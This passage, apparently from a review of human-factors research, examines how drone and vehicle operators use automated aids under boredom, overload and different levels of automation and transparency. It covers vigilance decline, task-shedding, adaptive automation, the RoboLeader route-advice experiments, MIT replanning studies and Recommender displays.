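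On the tank task, students with the 60% reliable aid stayed accurate for about 45 minutes. Their accuracy then fell for an hour, reaching nearly two standard deviations below its starting level in the seventh block, before recovering completely in the last 15 minutes. Students with the better aid also became less accurate at identifying tanks, but their decline lasted only about half an hour and ended sooner. Accuracy on the symbol task held up much better in the second hour, especially with the better aid.

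This fits the usual finding that performance declines more over time when a task is visually harder and demands more attention. The decline started unusually late, though, since most laboratory declines are well under way by the half-hour. This suggests operators on short shifts are less at risk than classic vigilance studies imply.

The individual numbers are imprecise because each block contained only seven to nine images of each type, so a single image was worth 11 to 14 percentage points of a student's score. The aid's reliability also varied a little between blocks, because an aid can't be right on exactly 60% of eight images. On the symbol task, both groups did worse in the second and fourth blocks than in the third. Harder images or a cluster of wrong recommendations would explain this better than fatigue, which doesn't normally come and go like that. Either could also have added to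 the large drop on the tank task in the seventh block.

Other evidence suggests that students were tiring, however. After about 45 minutes they let more images of both kinds expire unopened, equally with either aid. Their self-reported "task engagement", a questionnaire measure that combines energy, motivation and concentration, also fell by 1.31 standard deviations between the start and the end of the session, a very large drop.

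The students were mostly bored and did not find the work especially hard. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, they rated their workload at 39.65 with the 60% reliable aid and 32.26 with the more reliable one, both well below the midpoint. Distress did not rise, whereas it had risen by nearly a full standard deviation in an earlier one-hour vigil that involved watching symbols on a map. Worry increased moderately among students with the less reliable aid and hardly changed among the others.

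The researchers also looked for personality traits that would identify good operators and found none. Students who scored high on neuroticism or low on conscientiousness felt more distress, but neither trait predicted their performance. In the second hour, more distressed students were less accurate on the tank task with the 60% reliable aid and tended to be more accurate with the 86.7% reliable one.

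### Why tired students followed the aid less

The students adjusted well to their aid's overall reliability. In both tasks, those with the 86.7% reliable aid accepted far more advice than the other group did. The researchers expected both groups to accept more advice over time, because agreeing with the aid takes less effort than examining a picture of tanks.

On the tank task, dependence instead fell over the two hours with both aids, and it fell further and more erratically with the less reliable one. Students accepted too much of the aid's advice at the beginning and too little by the end, relative to how often the aid was right. Dependence showed no clear trend on the symbol task.

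Designers need a different remedy for a tired operator who stops using a good aid than for one who shows automation bias, the usual worry. Three possible explanations each fit only part of the data.

The oldest explanation comes from Joel Warm, a psychologist who argued that sustained attention gradually uses up limited mental resources. Consistent with this, performance declined more on the harder task, and the decline lasted longest with the aid that raised workload. But Warm's theory describes vigilance as demanding, stressful work, while these students reported low workload and no added distress. The researchers suggest that even light work may use up these resources slowly, which would explain why the decline began late. The recovery in the last 15 minutes is harder to explain if the resources were exhausted. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their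 routes, and they apparently made a final effort. If they could still identify tanks as well as at the start, at least part of the earlier decline must have come from lost motivation.

The idea that tired people save effort by lowering their standards and doing what is easiest accounts better for motivation. It fits the growing number of unopened images well, but it doesn't explain the falling dependence on the aid, since confirming the aid's answer would have been the easiest response. Students who reported lower engagement also depended on the aid no more than the others did.

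The researchers suggest task-shedding as an explanation, meaning that tired people drop some of their tasks to make the rest manageable. Deciding whether to believe the aid may feel like an extra task besides looking at the picture, so a tired student might stop doing it and judge the tanks without the aid.

A student who ignores the aid will still agree with it whenever both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the student is right about 70% of the pictures and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. The student will then agree with the 60% reliable aid on 54% of the pictures (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3). A student who began by accepting, say, 75% of the advice and then stopped considering it would therefore go from depending on the aid too much to depending on it slightly too little, as happened in the experiment, without deciding to distrust the aid.

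The same arithmetic makes it less likely that the students judged the tanks for themselves all along and merely got worse at it. If their unaided accuracy fell from 90% to 70%, agreement with the 86.7% reliable aid would drop from 79% to 65%, but agreement with the 60% reliable aid would drop only from 58% to 54%. The actual decline was steeper with the 60% reliable aid, so worsening judgment alone does not explain it.

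Task-shedding is therefore the most plausible of the three, but the experiment did not test it directly. The researchers recorded students' answers but not how they reached them. Eye tracking could have shown whether students looked at the recommendation before they decided. The effect of ignoring the aid also depends on how accurate it is. A student who can identify 70% of the pictures alone loses no accuracy by ignoring an aid that is right 60% of the time, but loses a lot by ignoring one that is right 86.7% of the time.

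### What the design can and cannot establish

The researchers assigned students to the two aids at random, so they can attribute the differences between the groups to reliability. They can't attribute the decline over time to fatigue as confidently, because everyone completed the eight blocks in the same order, and no comparison group took a break or started fresh in the second hour. Fatigue is a reasonable interpretation, but the images and the aid's errors also changed from block to block.

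The experiment shows how attention holds up under automated routing, but not whether the automation weakened it, because software handled allocation and rerouting for every student. Students who planned their own routes might have stayed more alert, or they might have had less attention left for the tanks. The routing software also never made a mistake, so the experiment can't show whether a tired student would have noticed a bad route. Route advice that the operator must approve is a separate problem.

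### The same simulator at a faster pace

The two-hour study, which was designed to be monotonous, followed an experiment in which many of the same researchers tried to overload participants. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2020) gave 101 students a mission with the same two image tasks. The US Air Force needed more drone operators and might have to recruit them from new groups, so the work began as part of a search for people who could do the job well. Lin (2017) set out to find what predicts performance and stress.

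The mission lasted an hour, and the aid was right 80% of the time. Half the students had about 6 events a minute to deal with and half had about 14, compared with 2 in the later study. The number of images stayed the same, so the extra load came entirely from the less important tasks.

As expected, the busier students rated their workload higher than the others did (57.1 against 46.2), were less accurate on the images (77.1% against 80.9%) and left more than twice as many unopened. Lin and colleagues had also predicted that overloaded students would rely on a fairly reliable aid to save effort, but the students overrode it more often. The effect was moderately large on the tank task (d = −0.62) and absent on the symbol task (d = −0.03). Conscientious students were especially likely to override the aid under high demand, perhaps because they felt they should take charge themselves.

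So dependence on the tank aid fell when students were overloaded or bored. If people used the aid to save effort, dependence should have risen in both situations. Task-shedding can explain both falls if people experience checking the aid as extra work.

Overriding the aid slightly lowered students' accuracy on the tank images. They were right about 75.7% of the images on average, but would have scored 80% by accepting every recommendation. They followed the aid on 72.9% of the images. If the 75.7% and 72.9% figures refer to the same set of images, students accepted about 80% of the correct recommendations and 43% of the wrong ones (a d′ of about 1). They could tell good advice from bad to some extent, but they rejected too much good advice to improve on the aid. On the symbol task, they were right 82.3% of the time, a little better than the aid alone.

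The same experiment compared management by consent with management by exception. Students using management by exception followed the aid slightly more (75.6% against 72.8%) and left more images unopened, but they were no more or less accurate and did not find the work easier. Some of the extra dependence on the aid may just be images that timed out, because under management by exception the aid's answer stands when nobody responds.

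Distress mattered more in this experiment than in the slower one. Matthews reports in *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations* that, among students under high demand, those who felt more distress neglected more images and were less accurate, with correlations with accuracy of −0.33 for symbols and −0.41 for tanks. Distress had no significant correlation with how often students followed the aid. Stressed operators are therefore likely to miss things, but designers cannot assume that stress makes people defer to an aid or reject it.

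### Other long or monotonous missions

In an earlier drone experiment in 2005, Gunn and colleagues had participants watch for threat warnings during a simulated target-acquisition task and found a vigilance decrement within 32 minutes. In a follow-up published in 2007, Parsons and colleagues let participants destroy the threat with the mouse after they detected it, and the decrement disappeared. Being able to act on a target seems to have kept participants interested in finding it.

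The two-hour study complicates that conclusion because its students also acted on what they saw, yet their accuracy still declined. Their answer on each tank image determined whether they authorised a strike. The decline came later than in the 2005 experiment, so action and variety may delay a decline without preventing it, but the experiments differ in too many ways to be sure. The 2007 task was short, and clicking "authorise" may be less absorbing than shooting at something.

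Hart (2010) studied boredom further at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*. Participants supervised a network of different kinds of uninhabited vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed the hostile ones. An automated planner did most of the work. Hart intended the simulation to resemble real drone missions, which can involve 8 to 12 hours with little to do.

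The participants spent most of their time distracted, and the share of time they gave the mission their full attention fell from hour to hour. This did not necessarily hurt their performance, which was better in some respects and worse in others than that of people with a moderate workload in an earlier study. More attention went with better performance, particularly in tracking, but some of the best performers concentrated intensely throughout while others stayed engaged by switching between the mission and other things.

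Hart's participants also kept themselves much busier than they needed to be, and they were busy for a similar share of the time whatever the mission required. The extra activity helped them search for and destroy targets, but it interfered with the planner's tracking. Accuracy scores on an image task would not measure this effect of boredom, because a restless operator can disturb software that is working well.

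The difference between the two long simulations may have to do with deadlines. In the two-hour study, an image vanished after 20 or 30 seconds, so even a brief lapse in attention could mean a missed decision. An operator who checks the mission only from time to time can do well only if decisions can wait, and in a job like authorising strikes on moving vehicles, they often could not.

### Switching on help when attention slips

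One proposed remedy is adaptive automation, in which the software takes over a task only when the operator seems to need help. To determine this, the software can use events in the mission, the operator's performance, physical signs such as heart activity, a model of how people usually cope, or a combination of these.

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, used participants' performance in spotting changes on a map as a running measure of how well they were keeping track of the situation. Participants supervised one drone and one ground vehicle in five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets that the drone found, dealt with obstacles in the ground vehicle's path and answered radio calls. Meanwhile, icons on the map occasionally jumped two squares, as they might if an enemy unit had moved,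 and participants had to press the space bar when they noticed.

A first experiment, with 16 young adults and no automation, tested whether the measure worked. Each participant flew eight missions with eight icon changes in each. They noticed only 35.2% of the changes that happened while they were working on the drone's targets, and 13.3% of those that happened while the ground vehicle's status bar was flashing for attention. When the drone had 20 targets instead of 10, the share they noticed while working on targets fell from 42.2% to 28.1%. Noticing changes therefore depended on how busy people were, which made it a reasonable trigger. The results are also a warning to designers of busy displays, since an alert about one vehicle can cause operators to miss changes elsewhere.

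The second experiment, with 16 more participants, added software that found and identified the drone's targets. The software stayed off in one condition. In the "static" condition it turned on halfway through every mission, and in the "adaptive" condition it turned on halfway through only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the icon changes by then. Each participant flew four missions in each condition.

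| Second half of the mission | No automation | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon changes noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0–100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Participants with either version of the automation noticed at least about twice as many changes as those without it, and answered more questions about where units were. Those with the adaptive version noticed more icon changes and had a lower workload than those with the static one, but did not do significantly better on the questions.

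Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that help works better when people get it only when they need it, but their participants nearly always needed it. The software stayed off in only four of the 64 missions in the adaptive condition. In the other 60, participants received the same help at the same moment as in the static condition. The results were also the same when the researchers left out the participants for whom the software had stayed off. Withholding help from people who were coping therefore cannot explain the adaptive condition's advantage of 15 percentage points. With only 16 participants, chance might explain it, even though the difference was statistically significant. The benefit of having software take over a task in a busy mission is much better established than the benefit of making the takeover adaptive.

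This experiment has two other limitations as evidence about oversight. The analysis of how well participants identified targets covered only the first half of each mission, before the software took over, so it does not show whether they would have caught the software's mistakes. The missions also lasted only five minutes. They show that automation can relieve an overloaded operator, but the students in the two-hour study were tired and had too little to do, so taking away another task could have made things worse.

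A system that can also hand tasks back might suit both kinds of operator. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested one at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. Twenty-four Army aviators, with an average of about 2,590 flight hours, worked on four cockpit-like tasks at once: responding to warning lights, setting radios, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel between tanks. A computer model estimated their workload from the combination of tasks under way. When the estimate rose above an upper limit, the system selected a task to automate, choosing the one expected to reduce workload most. When the estimate fell below a lower limit, the system selected a task to give back. The software performed the tasks imperfectly, with target scores of 80% to 85%.

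Each aviator completed four ten-minute sessions. In two of them, the system suggested a handover by changing the colour of a switch, and the aviator decided whether to flip it. In the other two, the system took over tasks and gave them back automatically. The aviator could not refuse, so the system had more authority than it would under management by exception. In one session of each kind, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a handover.

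Aviators understood the situation better when they handed tasks to the automation voluntarily than when the handover was forced. When the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions about it, comprehension scores (out of 1) for voluntary handovers averaged 0.85 without the extra panel and 0.82 with it, compared with 0.70 and 0.57 for forced ones. Some of this advantage may come from a question about which tasks had been under automation, because it is easier to remember a handover you chose yourself. On questions about simple facts, such as which lights were on, aviators did slightly better with forced handovers.

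Vogl and colleagues also conclude that the extra panel increased workload and reduced awareness, and recommend leaving it out during demanding phases of flight. Their published averages do not clearly support this. Aviators rated their workload at about 61 out of 100 with or without the panel. Their multitasking efficiency was higher with it (0.76 and 0.83, compared with 0.62 and 0.64), and so were their scores on questions about what would happen next. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the result for voluntary handovers deserves more weight than the one for the panel.

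The study compared ways of handing over control, but it had no condition with fixed automation or with no automation, so it does not show whether adaptive automation is better than either. The sessions lasted ten minutes and had a high workload, so the study also did not test bored operators, although the system's ability to return tasks to the operator was designed partly for them.

While the software was running the fuel task, the aviators spent about half as much time looking at it when they had switched it on themselves as when the handover was forced. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. But the software was managing the fuel imperfectly, and the trust questionnaire showed no significant difference between voluntary and forced handovers. On their own, the eye movements could equally indicate complacency.

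## Advice to change route: convoy and multi-vehicle replanning experiments

In the two-hour study, software changed the drones' routes without an operator's approval and never chose a bad one. When software can choose badly, requiring an operator to approve each change is one safeguard. The operator may catch a mistake, but every proposal interrupts whatever the operator was watching. Two American research programmes studied this trade-off. The US Army Research Laboratory varied how fully the software explained its proposals, while the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) varied how often proposals arrived and how much the software did on its own.

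### The RoboLeader convoy

Army researchers developed RoboLeader, a program that directs a team of robots on behalf of one person. In a 2010 study it shortened missions but did not help people detect more targets. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, ran two experiments to test whether people catch more of RoboLeader's mistakes when it explains its advice. They recruited through the University of Central Florida and analysed data from 60 people in each experiment, with an average age of about 21. They sent home another five people who fell asleep during their sessions.

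Each participant guided a convoy of their own crewed vehicle, a drone and an uncrewed ground vehicle through three missions of about 30 minutes. They watched camera feeds and clicked on any hostile people they saw among the civilians and friendly soldiers. They also read messages, which arrived from a commander or RoboLeader about every 30 seconds, and answered 18 questions per mission about their surroundings and the route.

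Six times per mission, the convoy approached a hazard marked on the map, such as a possible roadside bomb or dense fog, and RoboLeader proposed a detour. Four of the six proposals were correct, a reliability of about 66%, just under the 70% threshold. The other two were wrong because the original route was safe, which participants could have worked out if they had read and remembered the commander's messages. Once the participant acknowledged a proposal, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it.

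Wright and colleagues scored complacency as the number of wrong proposals a participant accepted, from 0 to 6 over the three missions. Someone who studied a wrong proposal and misjudged it therefore got the same score as someone who approved it without looking. The researchers tried to separate the two using decision time, assuming that a quick wrong acceptance meant little thought.

RoboLeader's messages differed between three groups of 20. The first group saw only that RoboLeader recommended a new route. The second also saw the reason, for example a potential bomb. The third saw the reason and how many hours earlier RoboLeader had received the report behind it.

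### Experiment 1: a reason helped, but its date did not

In the first experiment, the map showed hazards only on the original route. The researchers told participants that the detour was at least as safe as the original route but gave them no other information about it.

| Group average | No reason | Reason | Reason and age of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
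| Correct proposals rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Decision time when the advice was wrong | 7.6 s | 7.2 s | 7.9 s |
| Hostile targets detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 |
| False reports of targets | 20.8 | 16.4 | 17.3 |
| Trust score (12–84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

Participants who were shown no reason for the proposals accepted more than half of the wrong ones, and six of the 20 accepted them all. Those who were shown a reason accepted about a fifth of the wrong ones. Showing a reason thus raised the correct rejection rate from 46% to 81% but hardly changed the hit rate (93% and 91%). In the vehicle-selection experiment, by contrast, a fuller display raised the hit rate but did not change the correct rejection rate.

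One likely explanation for the improvement is that a reason gave participants something specific to check. If RoboLeader proposed a detour because of a possible bomb, they could look for a message from the commander about that bomb. Without a reason, they had to work out which hazard had prompted the proposal.

Also showing participants the age of the report removed most of this gain. Wright and colleagues had predicted that too much information would overload people, but the age was only a number of hours, and participants who saw it did not rate their workload as higher. If anything, they felt less rushed and less frustrated than those who saw only the reason.

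The researchers' other explanation, that the time stamp was ambiguous, fits better. They told participants what the number meant but not how to use it. A six-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. Participants who could not tell may have left the decision to RoboLeader. The time stamp may instead have made the advice look more authoritative. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because no group saw an equally short addition with a clear use.

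Decision times do little to clarify what happened. The researchers assumed that quicker acceptance indicates more complacency. By that measure, the group that saw only a reason was the most complacent when it erred, since its wrong acceptances took 6.1 seconds on average, compared with about 8 in the other two groups. But it made by far the fewest wrong acceptances, and its average is rough because only 11 of its members made any.

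The same group trusted RoboLeader less than the group that also saw the report's age, and rated it less usable than both other groups did. Lower trust was reasonable, since RoboLeader was wrong a third of the time. A designer who chose among the three displays by asking users which they liked would probably have rejected the one that worked best.

The researchers also used eye tracking to estimate mental effort from pupil size and the number and length of fixations (moments when the eye rests on one point). They had complete data for only 12 people per group and found no significant differences.

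### Experiment 2: fewer wrong acceptances, but more good advice rejected

In the second experiment, with 60 new participants, the map also showed hazards on the proposed detour. RoboLeader's explanations listed every hazard on both routes and whether it had given each a high, medium or low weight. As before, the third group also saw the age of each report.

| Group average | No reason | Reasons | Reasons and age of reports |
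|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals accepted (of 6) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| Correct proposals rejected (of 12) | 3.75 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Decision time when the advice was wrong | 11.1 s | 11.5 s | 12.3 s |
| Hostile targets detected | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |
| False reports of targets | 16.3 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Trust score (12–84) | 51.0 | 51.8 | 52.0 |

This time, explanations did not significantly affect how many wrong proposals people accepted, their route decisions overall or their trust. The explanations largely repeated what the map icons already showed, so they may have added little.

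Even without explanations, participants accepted an average of 1.00 wrong proposals, compared with 3.25 in the first experiment. Wright and colleagues call this strong evidence that knowing more about the surroundings can reduce complacency. But these participants also rejected more than four times as many correct proposals. The d′ and c for each group account for both changes.

| Estimated from group averages | d′ | c |
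|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, no reason | 1.4 | −0.8 |
| Experiment 1, reason | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Experiment 1, reason and age | 1.7 | −0.7 |
| Experiment 2, no reason | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Experiment 2, reasons | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Experiment 2, reasons and age | 1.3 | 0.0 |

These estimates are rough because they pool people who behaved very differently. Still, the two groups that were given no reason for the advice had almost the same d′, so participants with the fuller map were hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. They leaned slightly against agreeing, whereas the other group leaned strongly towards it. Disuse had mostly replaced misuse, although the complacency score alone makes this look like a large improvement.

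Wright and colleagues advise caution in comparing the experiments because the fuller map gave participants two pieces of information about the detour and only one about the original route. They say this gave participants more reasons to reject the detour than to accept it.

In both experiments, participants averaged more correct decisions than the 12 out of 18 they would have got by accepting every proposal. Group averages ranged from 14.1 to 15.7 in the first experiment and from 13.2 to 13.4 in the second. The group that saw the reason for a proposal, but no information about the detour, had the highest average.

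Wright and colleagues again used decision times to explain the errors. In the group that saw only the reasons, wrong acceptances took 14.4 seconds and correct rejections took 11.3, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that participants found the decisions hard. They suspected complacency where the two times were about equal, as in the group that also saw the reports' ages. However, the difference in the first group was not statistically significant, and people can also guess quickly when a decision is hard.

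The one modest result in the eye data, from 52 people this time, was that pupils were smaller on average in the groups that saw explanations. This would fit a lower mental workload, but fixations did not differ, and workload questionnaires showed no significant difference overall.

People who scored high on a questionnaire designed to measure complacency caught fewer wrong proposals than low scorers when explanations were available, as its designers would expect. But high scorers also rejected more correct proposals and trusted RoboLeader less. They seem to have been worse at telling correct proposals from wrong ones, rather than more trusting. In the first experiment, the questionnaire predicted neither trust nor the number of mistakes people caught.

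### Four strike drones

RoboLeader never acted without approval, but *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a study from MIT, compared different levels of software authority. One operator supervised four highly autonomous drones that had to destroy air defence targets, each target within its own time window. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time, so a strike lasting hours took 30 minutes.

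The drones took off with a complete plan, and the operator changed it as events required. New threats appeared on the map, and messages from intelligence commanders ordered changes that the operator had to make immediately. The operator could also ask for a target's time window to be moved back, if a drone was running late or too much was due to happen at once. The chance of approval depended on how many seconds before the deadline, t, the operator asked:

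P(approval) = 1 − e^(−t/450)

A request made one minute ahead had a 12% chance of success, and one made 15 minutes ahead had an 86% chance. Operators did not know the formula, but the researchers had told them that early requests were more likely to succeed. Planning ahead therefore helped, although a delay at one target could make the drone late for all later targets.

The study compared four levels of automation, corresponding to levels 1, 2, 4 and 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale, at a high and a low tempo of replanning. At the lowest level, operators managed the schedule and armed and fired the weapons themselves. At the third, which the researchers call collaborative, the software predicted when the operator would have too much to do and suggested ways to reduce the workload. The highest level was management by exception, which extended to arming weapons.

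Management by exception gave the best results on several measures, but drones also destroyed more friendly targets under it. The design suggests a possible reason. During a mission, a message might order the operator to remove a target from the list. At the lowest level of automation, an operator who missed the message would still have to arm and fire the weapon, and might remember or check the order before doing so. Under management by exception, the attack went ahead unless the operator stepped in.

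Total scores can hide such errors if they reward timely strikes but give too little weight to friendly deaths. Comparisons of overall accuracy, such as Lin and colleagues' later comparison of consent and exception, can hide them too.

The collaborative level produced the worst performance, contrary to what the researchers expected. Its display showed operators a graphic forecast of their future workload. The forecast was meant to reduce that workload, but operators responded by trying to perfect the schedules of all four drones at once instead of dealing with the next few events, and the extra planning overwhelmed them.

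Mitchell and colleagues also measured how long drones waited for the operator. Most of this waiting came from the operator losing track of the situation, and this waiting was hard to eliminate at any level of automation. The researchers conclude that there is a clear upper limit to how many vehicles one person can supervise, because someone has to stay aware of events even when software handles most of the tasks.

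### How often to propose a new plan

Later MIT experiments gave operators a planner that could produce a new, theoretically better schedule about every ten seconds. Few people could evaluate plans at that pace, so Cummings, How and colleagues tested slower rates in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011). Each of the 31 participants supervised an uncrewed boat and three drones, one of them armed. The vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked those they found and destroyed any that were hostile.

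The vehicles divided the work among themselves by a kind of auction. Each vehicle bid on a task according to how much the task would improve its own plan, and the highest bidder took it. The operator chose the tasks, identified the targets and approved each missile launch. The operator could also add a search task in an area that seemed to be getting too little coverage, which made the vehicles redistribute the work.

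A green button and a sound signalled that a new plan was ready. Each operator completed three ten-minute sessions, with prompts every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, or about 20, 13 and 5 times per session. The experiment used a single display, so pressing the button replaced the map with a screen comparing the current and proposed plans. Operators could accept the proposal, keep the current plan or try adding tasks to see what would have to be dropped in exchange.

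*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, by Maere, Clare and Cummings, reports that more frequent prompts increased workload and lowered performance in the earlier experiment. Poor performance was also associated with disagreement between operator and software about when to consider a new plan.

Only nine of the 31 participants reliably looked at new plans when the software prompted them. Cummings and colleagues call these nine "consenters" because they followed the software's timing, though they changed about a third of the schedules it proposed. The other 22 ignored the prompts or responded only some of the time, and they performed significantly worse.

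This does not prove that responding to prompts improves performance. Participants' own behavior determined their group, and those who were already struggling may have ignored the prompts because they had no time to respond. The consenters also played more video games than average, which may have helped them with the simulator.

To find out what human judgment added, Cummings and colleagues compared the nine consenters with an operator who played a perfectly obedient human. This operator opened every new plan on request, accepted it in under half a second and never created a search task. The operator completed 27 sessions, nine at each prompt rate.

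The consenters' vehicles found 20% to 50% more of the available targets than the obedient operator's, depending on the prompt rate. They also searched up to 30% more ground when prompts came every 30 or 45 seconds, but not when prompts came every two minutes. Human involvement made no measurable difference to how well the vehicles tracked targets or how many hostile targets they destroyed. People could help the software decide where to look, but they could not improve on its performance in rapid calculations or tasks with fixed rules.

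The comparison probably exaggerates what an average operator would contribute, because it compares the best third of the participants with an operator who never questioned a plan. It also does not show how much of the gain came from examining the proposed plans, because the consenters, unlike the obedient operator, could create search tasks whenever they noticed a gap on the map.

Among the consenters, prompts every 30 seconds led to less ground searched and fewer targets found than prompts every two minutes, while prompts every 45 seconds worked about as well as those every two minutes. The difference may not be entirely an effect on people, because the obedient operator's vehicles also covered more ground as the interval grew, even though prompts could not distract that operator. Cummings and colleagues explain that the vehicles searched when they had no other task, which happened more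 often when other tasks had to wait for the next plan.

Workload does not clearly explain the difference either. The consenters were busy about 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% at which performance had dropped in earlier research, and this figure did not differ significantly between prompt rates. It excludes time spent only watching the screen, so they may have had less spare time than it implies.

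In the follow-up, Maere and colleagues let operators set the prompt rate themselves, starting from one of three intervals. Most operators changed it, and they favoured particular intervals regardless of where they had started. The designers' choice of starting interval still affected how well the mission went, even though operators could change it. More replanning led to more destroyed targets but worse tracking, so an operator's preferred rate may suit one part of the mission but not another.

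Maere and colleagues recommend that future systems let operators adjust the rate, though they note that the full effect on missions needs more research. Their findings are good evidence that people have preferences about interruptions, but weaker evidence that those preferences improve oversight.

### When proposals take attention from the scene

RoboLeader made six proposals in half an hour, and participants took about 12 seconds over each one even with the fuller map. They therefore spent little more than a minute per mission on the proposals, and the simulation was paused for part of that time. So it is not surprising that people who had more to read and took longer to decide in the second experiment did not detect significantly fewer targets than people in the first. A real convoy would keep moving while its commander thought about the route, so we can infer little from this result about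 the harm long deliberation could do in the field.

The clearest hint that reading messages may have kept participants' eyes off the cameras comes from the longest messages. In the second experiment, participants who saw both reasons and report ages detected about 40 targets, compared with 48 for those who saw reasons alone. However, the difference was only borderline significant, and the shorter messages in the first experiment produced no comparable difference. The eye-tracking results cannot confirm or rule out this explanation, because they are averaged over whole missions and do not show where participants looked when a proposal arrived.

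Attention may also have moved the other way, from the route decisions to the surroundings. Wright and colleagues suspect this happened in the first experiment, where participants who saw the age of the report answered questions about their surroundings better than those who saw only the reason, yet accepted more than twice as many wrong proposals. This is plausible, since approving a proposal unread is the quickest way to get back to the cameras, but the evidence is mixed because these participants did not detect more targets.

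The conflict was sharper in MIT's replanning experiment, where prompts came up to 20 times in ten minutes at the fastest rate and operators lost sight of the map while considering a plan. If they took 12 seconds per plan, as with RoboLeader, 20 plans would have hidden the map for 40% of the session, compared with 10% for five plans. The consenters were not noticeably busier at the fastest rate, so they must have spent less time on each plan or on other work. Either would make it harder to notice areas the vehicles had neglected, where human judgment seems to have helped most.

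The strike study shows that even a modest number of suggestions can absorb an operator's attention if they raise a larger planning problem. Less frequent prompts would not have solved this, because the forecast of future overload drew operators away from the next few events. A short proposal with a reason that the operator can check against the map requires much less attention.

Operators can also give proposals too little attention. MIT's obedient operator approved each plan in less than half a second. This left more time for the map, but the operator never changed a plan or sent the vehicles to search a neglected area.

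## Showing operators why a vehicle was recommended

In the RoboLeader experiments, reasons helped participants catch mistakes when the map showed little about the proposed route, but not when it already showed the hazards the reasons described. Psychologists at the University of Western Australia have studied explanations in more detail with the vehicle-selection task. They consulted Australian defence specialists when designing the displays. Their aid, the Recommender, explains its advice with charts and symbols instead of written messages. Each participant completes more than 100 missions, compared with 18 route decisions in RoboLeader, so the researchers have more chances to see how people handle wrong advice.

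### How the task works

For each mission, the operator compares two vehicles on travel time, discoverability (how easily others could spot them) and fuel use, then accepts the Recommender's Plan A or switches to Plan B. The map shows a number for each vehicle on each factor, and lower numbers are always better.

On easier missions, one factor has most of the weight, for example 80%, and the right vehicle is the one that does better on it. On harder missions, no single factor decides the choice. If the weights are 40%, 40% and 20%, the right vehicle is the one that does better on two of the three factors.

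The map also shows four hazard symbols, such as a thunderstorm. A letter and a number beside each symbol indicate which factor the hazard changes and by how much. A hazard matters only if it lies on a vehicle's path, so the operator has to ignore the rest.

Suppose the choice is between a drone and a ground vehicle. A storm on the drone's path adds 10 minutes to its journey, and mud on the ground vehicle's path adds 6 units to its fuel use. Two other hazards lie off both paths. The numbers are invented.

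| Factor | Weight | Drone | Ground vehicle | Better vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 40% | 20 + 10 = 30 | 26 | Ground vehicle |
| Discoverability | 40% | 45 | 30 | Ground vehicle |
| Fuel | 20% | 30 | 38 + 6 = 44 | Drone |

The ground vehicle is the right choice because it is better on factors that carry 80% of the weight. But the Recommender omits the storm and calculates that the drone will arrive in 20 minutes, ahead of the ground vehicle. The drone then seems better on time and fuel, which together carry 60% of the weight, so it becomes Plan A, and the operator should instead choose the ground vehicle, Plan B.

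How hard it is to find the mistake depends on the display. The researchers have used three versions.

| Display | What it adds | How to find the missing storm |
|---|---|---|
| Low transparency | Table rows sized by the weight of each factor | Redo the comparison from the map |
| Medium transparency | Which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each factor, and bars with its final scores | See that the drone's time is 20 and work out that it should be 30 |
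| High transparency | A symbol above the bar for each hazard included, with the amount added or subtracted | See that the drone's time bar has no storm symbol |

The Recommender can also include a hazard but add the wrong amount of time for it. If it added 3 minutes for the storm instead of 10, the high-transparency display would still show the storm symbol. An operator who looked only for missing symbols would not notice the mistake. To find it, the operator would have to compare the "3" on the chart with the "10" on the map.

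Some of the Recommender's mistakes don't change its recommendation. If it had included the storm and omitted the mud, it would have underestimated the ground vehicle's fuel use but still correctly recommended it. The researchers include missions like this so that participants have to find the error and work out whether it affects the recommendation, rather than switch to Plan B whenever they spot one.

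### A poor aid and a good one

Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, tested whether a fuller display could prevent the disuse and misuse they expected with poor and good aids, respectively. They assigned 193 people, mostly young adults, to a Recommender that was either 65% or 90% reliable and to either the medium or high display. Participants had up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions. The researchers described the poorer aid as "only reasonably reliable" and the better one as highly reliable but not perfect, but gave neither percentage.

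Participants also had to judge whether the Recommender's information was accurate. They scored a hit only if they accepted a correct Plan A and also judged the information correctly. When measuring the Recommender's reliability, the researchers counted a mission against it if its information was wrong, even if Plan A was right.

Hit rates averaged 94% with the high-transparency display and 88% with the medium-transparency one. People using the less reliable aid had a much lower hit rate than those using the more reliable one with the medium-transparency display (d = 1.06), but the difference was not significant with the high-transparency display. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency removed the extra disuse that comes with an unreliable aid.

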